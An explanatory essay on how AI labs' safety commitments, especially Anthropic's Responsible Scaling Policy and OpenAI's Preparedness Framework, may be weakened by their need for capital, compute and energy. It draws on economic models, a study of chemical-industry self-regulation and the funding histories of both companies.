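# AI labs' safety commitments and their dependence on capital and energy

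## What labs promise and what they must buy

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish policies on how they will handle models that could cause a catastrophe. They build those models partly with money from investors, lenders and suppliers, and whether the need for this money has weakened the policies is disputed. Two announcements by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate the question. On 12 February 2026 it announced that it had raised $30 billion, and on 24 February it published a new version of its safety policy that omitted a promise from the 2023 original. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, summarises that promise as a commitment to pause the development and deployment of models if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

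The funding round and the policy rewrite came close together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Companies take months to negotiate a round of that size and months to rewrite a policy, so the order of the announcements is weak evidence of the order of the decisions. Faster competition could have pushed Anthropic towards both. Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite included inconclusive tests and slow governments. The company could still pause after the change, and in November 2026 it delayed its next model by six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

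### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ a good deal. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve, and for halting development in eight.

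Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated dangerous ability. Each commitment needs a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a consequence. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a worked example in which the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

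That ability is hard to test directly. The ideal experiment would give novices the model, some basic equipment and the task of building a weapon, then compare them with novices who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in, or by having a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel and turning the transcripts into test questions. The most common tests are simpler sets of written questions that are much easier than the real task. They rest on the assumption that a model that fails the easier test cannot do the real task.

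Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not establish that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A lab can partly allow for these problems by requiring safeguards when a model comes near the threshold, though someone at the lab still has to judge what counts as near.

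In the Carnegie Endowment's example, the safeguards cover two routes to misuse. A determined user must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from the model, and a terrorist group must be highly unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse, so protection against one route is worth little without protection against the other. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not release the model, or even store it, until it can, which probably means halting development at the first warning signs. A promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are ready is called a pause commitment, and it is the expensive part of the arrangement.

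OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model with a "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model, Astra, had reached Critical for the first time, so the stricter duties applied. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

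The lab that writes a safety framework can also rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for implementing the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board does this "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body without a financial stake that elects a majority of the directors, but consultation does not give the trust a veto. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The company's leadership also makes the final decision on releases, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

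Labs routinely revise their safety policies, and the revisions do not always loosen them. Anthropic published nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. In May 2025 it widened the group of company insiders that its security standard did not have to protect against, but in April 2026 it gave the LTBT the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, according to its public change log. Whether a lab has weakened its policy therefore depends on the wording of the revisions, not their number.

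According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A lab can meet this disclosure requirement while weakening a promise. The labs have also written separate documents for regulators. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as its framework for Senate Bill 53, and the RSP as its voluntary policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to the new legal requirements.

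### Compute, electricity and the terms of the money

Compute is the computing capacity that a lab uses to train and run models. Training one large model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the lab pays for them before the model is ready to sell. Every answer to a user also takes chip time, so costs grow with the number of customers. Data centres take years to plan and build, and the companies that build them want a committed buyer first. Labs therefore sign multi-year contracts for compute long before they know what they will earn.

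The computing that labs buy runs on electricity, which is scarce enough where they need it that they now describe their deals in units of power. Anthropic, for example, announced an expanded partnership with Google and the chip company Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of compute. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Safety work uses the same supply of compute as a lab's other work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A lab that is short of chips has to choose between monitoring its models more closely and using those chips for something else.

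In February 2026, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $14 billion, less than half the size of its $30 billion funding round. By its own account, its revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. That growth is a large part of why it needed the money, because a lab growing that fast has to order computers for next year's customers, and this year's income does not cover them. Anthropic said it would spend the money on research, product development and infrastructure.

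The terms on which a lab raises outside money may affect its freedom to stop more than the total does. Investors who buy equity get a share of the company. They cannot demand their money back, but they profit if the company becomes more valuable. Their shares usually carry votes, although a company can separate the right to control its decisions from the claim on its profits. A lab that takes on debt must pay interest and repay the loan on fixed dates, whatever it decides about its models, and the lender can attach conditions.

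Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. A lab that signs for $1 billion of compute a year owes that amount even if it trains nothing that year. The contract resembles a debt, except that the lab gets the use of machines instead of cash. During a pause in training, the lab could use them to serve existing customers or do safety research, so stopping usually costs less than the full bill.

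Some investors in AI labs are also their suppliers and customers. A chip maker or cloud company buys shares in a lab, the lab spends some of the money on the investor's chips or data centres, and the investor may use the lab's models in its own products or resell them. The February round included part of earlier investments by Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on NVIDIA's chips, among others, and Microsoft offers Claude to its cloud customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft also holds 27% of OpenAI after investing $13.8 billion. In such deals, the lab may have less money to spend freely than the headline figure suggests. The investor also has a larger interest in the lab's next model than the figure suggests, because it stands to gain from selling chips or cloud services as well as from its shares.

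### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Directors of an ordinary company who gave up a large profit for safety would have to defend the choice as good for shareholders in the long run, while directors of a public benefit corporation can defend it by citing the stated purpose. But the law doesn't require them to make that choice. They have wide discretion over how much weight the purpose gets, and in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for striking the wrong balance. The corporate form also doesn't limit how much of the company outsiders may own, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, according to Fortune. Anthropic has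 an additional check in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose power over board seats, the company says, helps insulate its mission from short-term commercial pressure. That is plausible on paper, but whether it works depends on what the directors do when a promise conflicts with a deal.

### Five outcomes for a promise

Labs have several options short of openly breaking a commitment. Suppose a lab promises, "We will not release any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have spent thirty days trying to defeat its safeguards, and failed."

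| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The wording stands and the lab acts on it. | The lab completes the thirty-day test before every release that the promise covers. |
| Narrowed | The promise covers fewer models, risks or situations. | The lab now tests only models for the general public and exempts those for business customers. |
| Made conditional | The promise holds only if something else is true. | The lab will run the test unless a rival has already released a similar model. |
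| Replaced by a softer duty | A weaker obligation takes the place of the old one. | The lab will publish a report on its safeguards, and may release the model whatever the report contains. |
| Dropped | The promise disappears and nothing takes its place. | The next version of the framework has no passage on outside testing. |

The exemption for a rival's release is a competitor clause, wording that lets a lab's safety duties depend on what its rivals do.

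Real revisions fit these categories less neatly. A lab can narrow one promise and drop another in the same document, and it can add new ones, as Anthropic did for the LTBT. The category also depends on how one states the original promise. Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what other labs do, which looks like a dropped promise. But it still lists circumstances, defined by the position of its rivals, in which it will delay development, so one could also call the promise conditional.

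A finding of "kept" is also weak evidence of a lab's commitment, because some promises have never required a sacrifice. A commitment survives if the lab still honours it, in its original sense, when doing so requires one. If the invented lab never builds a model that could help a novice make a weapon, it keeps its promise, but we learn little about whether it would do so under pressure. Suppose instead that it has such a model ready for sale, a competitor released a similar one last week, and the testers defeat the safeguards on day 29. If the lab holds the model back, repairs the safeguards and restarts the thirty days, the promise has survived.

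## How a need for capital could wear a promise down, in theory

A lab that restarts a thirty-day test loses sales, and it usually knew of that risk when it made the promise. Economists and organisation theorists have long studied why people make such promises sincerely and later abandon them. Only some of their explanations involve money, so anyone who blames capital for a weakened promise has to explain what effect capital would have that the other causes would not.

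### Time inconsistency

A promise is time-inconsistent when it is best to make now but will no longer be best to keep when it falls due. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-informed decision-maker whose aims never change can face this problem. In one of its examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. People would live elsewhere if they believed that the government would never build dams and levees there. But once the houses exist, the government's best course is to protect them, and people who foresee this build there anyway.

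Patents are a closer parallel to the labs' situation. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage research. Once someone has invented a product, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but a government that allowed this would get fewer inventions in future.

In the two-period version of the argument, a policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and other people make decisions x₁ and x₂. People choose x₁ based partly on what they expect π₂ to be, so the best advance plan accounts for the effect of π₂ on x₁. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so a policymaker looking for the best π₂ at that point ignores this effect and will generally depart from the plan. The planned and later choices of π₂ agree only if π₂ has no influence on x₁, or if x₁ makes no difference to the result.

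For a lab, π₂ is what it does when a model reaches a dangerous threshold, and x₁ is what other people did because they believed its promise. Researchers joined, customers signed contracts, and legislators perhaps held back from writing stricter rules. The lab already has those benefits by the time it must act on the promise. Keeping it then means bearing the cost of a pause, and the remaining benefit is a better reputation in later dealings. One would therefore expect labs to weaken expensive promises when those promises are about to apply, and to leave distant ones alone. If staff and legislators expect this too, they will give little weight to the lab's promises.

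A promise could wear down this way even without a financier. Kydland and Prescott wanted policymakers to follow rules because choosing the best action at each moment gives a worse result overall, not because policymakers are "stupid or evil." They preferred simple rules, which make departures obvious, and suggested a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. With such a delay, a lab could not immediately change a promise that had become hard to keep. California's disclosure law imposes no such delay.

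### A three-month withdrawal under two contracts

Financing can change how tempted a lab is to break a safety promise. Suppose a lab has to withdraw its only product for three months to keep such a promise. Each month, the product earns $3 billion and the lab's compute costs $2 billion. The lab values keeping its promise at $5 billion, which includes the staff and customers it would lose by breaking it and the weight of its founders' convictions.

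| | Compute it can cancel | Take-or-pay compute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Compute bill saved | $6 billion | Nothing |
| Net cost of withdrawal | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| Value of keeping the promise | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Decision | Keeps it | Breaks it |

The lab has the same values and the same dangerous product in both cases, and no investor has asked it for anything. It breaks the promise because of a contract it signed earlier, perhaps for a good price and without thinking about safety. Contracts can also mix the two kinds of compute. With these figures, the lab keeps its promise as long as less than a third of its compute bill is fixed. The fixed share can be larger if the lab finds a use for the idle machines.

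Being able to afford the withdrawal is different from the withdrawal being worth it. Under take-or-pay, the lab pays out $6 billion over the three months with no income. With $10 billion in cash it can cover this itself, but with $4 billion it must ask financiers for the other $2 billion. The larger reserve doesn't make a $9 billion loss worth taking for a $5 billion benefit. But if the founders value the promise at $12 billion, the lab with $10 billion keeps it. The lab with $4 billion also wants to keep it, but depends on financiers who may not care about the promise at all.

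### Control when a founder runs short of cash

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) analyses a bargain between a founder with no wealth and a rich investor. The investor cares only about money, while the founder also values other things about the project. Their contract cannot cover every future event, so it matters who holds the control rights, the power to decide what the company does.

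*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) illustrates the model with a founder who owns 10% of a project's cash flows and an investor who owns the rest. The founder also gets satisfaction worth $100 from continuing the project. If continuing loses $200, the two are better off overall if they stop, but a founder in control continues because the founder's share of the loss is only $20. If continuing loses $80, they are better off overall if they continue, but an investor in control stops to avoid a $72 share of the loss.

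The founder and the investor could correct either mistake by bargaining if both had money, but only the investor does. In the $200 case, the investor can pay the founder to stop. In the $80 case, the founder would gain $92 from continuing and the investor would accept anything above $72 to allow it, but the founder has no cash to offer. A founder who has given up control may therefore be unable to pay the investor to change a decision, even when the change is worth more to the founder than it costs the investor.

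The same arithmetic applies if the founder's satisfaction comes from holding a dangerous model back. A founder who controls the lab will hold the model back at a cost of $80, but investors will release it once they have control. In the invented lab, the financiers who supply the missing $2 billion could make their money conditional on the product's return.

This result does not favour founders in general. Hart's examples of private benefits include reputation and jobs for incompetent friends, and the benefit a lab's founder enjoys most might be building the world's most powerful model. Investors who feared for their money could then be more cautious than the founder. The economic model also includes only the interests of the founder and the investor, so a decision that is efficient for those two could still be terrible for everyone else.

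Raising money does not always mean losing control. If a project will earn enough to repay the investor whatever the founder decides, the founder can borrow and keep every decision. Otherwise, Aghion and Bolton propose making control depend on events. The investor has control when pursuing cash does little harm to the two parties' joint interests, and the founder has control when it would destroy more than it earns. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that this result needs an additional condition.

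Real contracts broadly resemble those in the model. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies, and Hart compares their findings with the model. Investors and founders often divided votes, board seats and claims on cash separately, and made them depend on performance. Investors took full control of companies that did badly and gave up most of their control in those that did very well. They also had less control in late funding rounds. These were mostly young software and information technology companies that needed much less capital than an AI lab, but the pattern suggests that if financiers have taken over a lab's safety decisions, their power should appear in board seats, vetoes or loan conditions, and should grow when the lab is in trouble. A large sale of shares to eager investors is weaker evidence of such control.

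### Dependence on a supplier

A company can influence a lab without holding any votes. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) examined how organisations come under the influence of whoever holds the resources they need. The concentration and availability of a resource both matter. The online notes *Resource Dependence Theory* equate one organisation's power over another with the other's dependence on it.

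A lab's scarce resource may be chips or electricity, in which case a supplier's power depends on how hard it would be to replace. A cloud company that provides most of a lab's compute could delay the next delivery or offer worse terms at renewal, while a small shareholder could do neither. A supplier that has built data centres for one lab also depends on that lab's business. A lab with a single supplier would probably give way more easily than a lab with three, even if both had raised the same amount of money.

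Governments also hold scarce resources, and one of Pfeffer and Salancik's case studies was about American defence contractors. A government that controls permits or contracts could press a lab to loosen or tighten its safeguards.

The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) addresses the criticism that the theory has become little more than an appealing metaphor. The problem is acute for labs because managers who depend on a supplier may do what it wants before it asks, leaving no letter or vote as evidence. A better test would compare a lab's behavior before and after it finds a second supplier.

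### A race without investors

Labs could also abandon their promises even if they owed nobody anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

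A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

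s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

Less obviously, information about capability can increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is one half if neither team knows any capabilities, and two thirds if each knows only its own or both know both. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts them to stay ahead. Teams without this information have less reason to cut precautions. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

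This model leaves out money, so it shows that competition alone could make labs less careful. One can add money through the model's existing variables. A lab with large debts may go bankrupt if it loses, which amounts to a higher e. Plentiful capital may also pay for more teams, which raises n. Cheap money could therefore make the race more dangerous even if every lab had ample cash, and one could not detect this by studying a single lab's finances.

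The model has a single race with one winner, while real labs release one AI system after another and share the market, so its percentages should not be taken as forecasts. More usefully, it suggests that promises are likely to weaken when rivals draw level. It also suggests that labs have a reason to write competitor clauses, since a precaution puts a team at less of a disadvantage if its rivals take it too.

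### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

Rivals could agree on precautions, but an agreement does little if nobody punishes those who break it. The American chemical industry provides a long test of this. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public came to distrust the whole industry. Favourable opinion fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join.

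King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of work companies should do, but not how far they should cut pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

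Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Some expected bad companies to join for the good name and do little. Others thought that embarrassment in front of fellow executives, new norms and shared know-how would be enough. King and Lenox tested both views on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

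Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, but so were companies that polluted more than their peers. Members then improved more slowly than non-members by this relative measure. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, so they urged caution about saying the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster.

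Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could have presented as a success. But after 1990 non-members sped up their annual reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. This may be because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

Later studies found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership reduced accidents, by 2.99 a year per 100 plants (69.3%) under one method but only 0.66 under another. The results may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm other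 people. If so, labs will probably be better at keeping promises to protect their model weights, which are valuable property, than promises that mainly protect other people.

Outside inspection may not solve the problem. From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify its members. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), found no significant fall in members' emissions relative to other plants as a result of certification. The auditors certified that a company had a management system, not that it had reached a particular level of pollution. A lab could likewise pass an audit of its safety procedures without meeting any fixed standard of safety.

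King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, regulation reduced the competition between them, and a government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its own findings on a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

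Like the chemical companies, AI labs largely judge their own compliance. But outsiders can watch a dozen labs more easily than 1,500 chemical companies, and a lab that breaks its own published promise cannot hide behind a trade body. King and Lenox's study is evidence that companies exploit weak enforcement, but its regressions included no measure of debt or cash, so it leaves open whether companies short of money do so more.

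### How capital can protect a promise

More capital can also make a promise easier to keep. The hypothetical lab with $10 billion in cash can get through its withdrawal without asking anyone's permission, and in Hart's account founders keep control when a project can safely repay its investors. A big funding round could therefore make a lab more independent, as long as the lab doesn't spend the money on new fixed commitments or give up control to get it.

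Keeping a promise can also bring in income. Suppose that businesses reward the invented lab's restraint with contracts worth another $5 billion. The promise is now worth $10 billion to the lab, so the lab keeps it even under take-or-pay. Financiers gain by lending the missing $2 billion if the full $10 billion is future income. But if half of it reflects the founders' conviction, financiers count only $5 billion of income against $9 billion of losses and would prefer that the lab resume selling.

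A promise that could cost a lab sales may also attract researchers and customers who want a careful lab. Any lab can announce that it cares about safety, but a promise to stop selling is expensive for a lab that expects to break its own rules or cut corners on safeguards. A careful lab should need to stop less often, so it can expect the promise to cost less. Researchers and customers can therefore use the promise to find a careful lab, but only if they can tell whether the lab keeps it. Responsible Care attracted heavy polluters partly because outsiders could not easily tell one member from another.

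### Telling capital from competition and honest learning

A lab may also revise a promise because it has learned something, for example that its tests are uninformative or that a safeguard is useless. Such a revision can be right even if it saves the lab money, so a loosened promise does not by itself count against the lab. But the three explanations lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | Need for capital | Competition | Honest learning |
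|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fixed payments have grown large relative to cash, or financiers have gained a say | A rival has released a comparable model | New test results or incidents bear on the promise |
| Promises that change | Those that would interrupt income or put a financing at risk | Those that would let rivals get ahead | Those that the evidence undermines, cheap or expensive |
| Direction of change | Costly duties loosen while cheap ones stay or multiply | Duties loosen or come to depend on rivals | Some duties loosen and others tighten |
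| Labs that change first | Those with little cash and large fixed bills | Those with close rivals, rich or poor | Those with the relevant evidence, whatever their finances |
| What would bring the promise back | Cash without conditions, or contracts the lab can cancel | A rule that binds every rival | Better tests or safeguards |

Some of the evidence fits more than one explanation. A revision shortly before a model reaches a threshold is consistent with time inconsistency, but that is also when labs learn most about their tests. A large funding round could have made a lab more beholden to its investors or less in need of money. Capital and competition are especially hard to separate because labs raise money to keep up with each other. The most informative comparison would be between a lab with ample cash and close rivals and a lab with heavy debts and no close rival. If only the indebted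 lab loosened its promises, that would favour the capital explanation.

A lab's stated reasons for changing a promise are weak evidence, because a lab under financial pressure would also prefer to say that it had learned something. Its earlier documents are more useful. If they record doubts about a test from before the lab's costs grew, its claim to have learned something is more credible, and more so if the same evidence led it to tighten another rule and delay a profitable release.

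## 2018 to 2024: outside money arrives and the first safety frameworks are written

Researchers and wealthy donors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In April 2018, more than five years before the first safety framework, it published a Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

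This promise is the opposite of a competitor clause, because a rival's progress would have required OpenAI to give up more. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, it amounts to having no enmity towards a careful rival. But OpenAI would judge for itself which rivals were careful, and it planned to work out the details case by case, offering only a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

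OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it expected to need "substantial resources". Its leaders were already thinking about where those resources would come from. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that in November 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in a private journal that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was going to become a benefit corporation months later. GeekWire's *Jury finds Musk waited too long to sue OpenAI and Microsoft* reports that in March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, questioned in an email whether OpenAI's donors knew about its commercial plans.

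Both documents became public through a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024 over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict did not address the suit's central questions, including whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Michigan Public, 2026), but the evidence from the trial is still useful.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's first $1 billion

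By 2018 OpenAI's research was expensive. It had trained a team of AI players to beat strong humans at the video game Dota 2, which probably cost millions of dollars in computing. It had also paid its research director more than $1.9 million in 2016. Many rival labs belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for servers (Kahn 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). Musk, the largest early donor, cut back his commitment in early 2018 and left the board.

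In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while still serving its mission. The new company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

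OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. It negotiated them with each investor, and in 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Even a low cap does little to make an investor patient, because it only determines who gets the profits after an enormous success. Until then, an investor gains from growth much as any shareholder would.

OpenAI relied on control rights to protect its mission. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." The documents opened with a warning in a large purple box. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's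 Gain* quotes a later version of the warning, which told investors that the company "may never make a profit" and could reinvest all its cash. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors".

Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft received a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit company, Brockman told Kahn, and the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not yet used. OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's profit cap.

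Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its pre-AGI technology. OpenAI (2019) presented this as a way to avoid commercial pressure, since building its own product "would mean changing our focus." Brockman said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. Under the agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced this limit through OpenAI's later statements, and it apparently ended in April 2026.

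On these public terms, OpenAI had sold a share of its profits but kept control of its decisions, though a less public term may have weakened that control. Dario Amodei, then a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, had a top safety demand in the Microsoft negotiations, which was to preserve the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger under that promise, according to his private notes, which the New Yorker obtained and Tech Brew summarises.

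If the notes are right, this is the clearest case before 2024 of an investor gaining power over a safety promise. The Charter's wording stayed the same, but the promise now held only if Microsoft agreed. Research on financial contracts suggests looking for this kind of evidence, a specific veto in a specific deal. The notes are obviously weakened as evidence because their author went on to run OpenAI's main rival. As far as anyone outside the two companies knows, the veto has never mattered in practice, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would have used it.

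### Anthropic's founders leave and raise money of their own

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. According to Fortune, they were partly concerned that OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. Two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment, according to a press report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*.

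Money was only part of the quarrel. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the chance that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei also distrusted Altman, who he thought had not been open about the Microsoft deal and told people what they wanted to hear. To Vima also reports disputes over power and credit. Amodei has since played down "any drama about why who left what", in remarks quoted by Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on why he left OpenAI* (2026). The departure was therefore not simply a protest against outside capital, which Anthropic soon needed in large amounts.

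Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of the second round came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates, which became Anthropic's largest outside investor. FTX collapsed that November, and the administrators of its bankruptcy later sold the stake for more than $1.3 billion. The shares carried no votes, so neither the bankruptcy nor the sale gave anyone a say over Anthropic's models.

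Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic around the start of 2023. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and a month later Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Both companies supplied Anthropic with computing power, and neither received a seat on its board. Because it had two suppliers, Anthropic depended less on either one than OpenAI did on Microsoft.

Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust and wrote it into the company's charter when they closed a funding round in May 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. That September, Anthropic said the number of directors the trust could elect would rise over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Outside investment might threaten the company's mission, but under the founders' design it would also give the trust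 more power over the board.

The design of Anthropic's trust had two gaps. First, the founders and investors still chose most of the board in 2023, so the trust could not yet have stopped a decision they favoured. Second, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, but it also made the trust's independence depend partly on who owned the shares.

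### Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the RSP on 19 September 2023, six days before it announced the Amazon deal. It modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set out the precautions required for a given degree of danger.

| Level | Models | Precautions for storing the model | Precautions for using it |
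|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (all Anthropic's models in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of use | Security against opportunistic attackers, and tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, misuse detection |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model could replicate itself | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat | World-class experts try to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and fail |
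| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define this before training an ASL-3 model | Not yet written | Not yet written |

The central promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to take the matching precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stressed that the company was adopting it unilaterally.

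To know when to pause, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then grow fourfold before the next test without reaching that level. If a test gave a warning and the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate.

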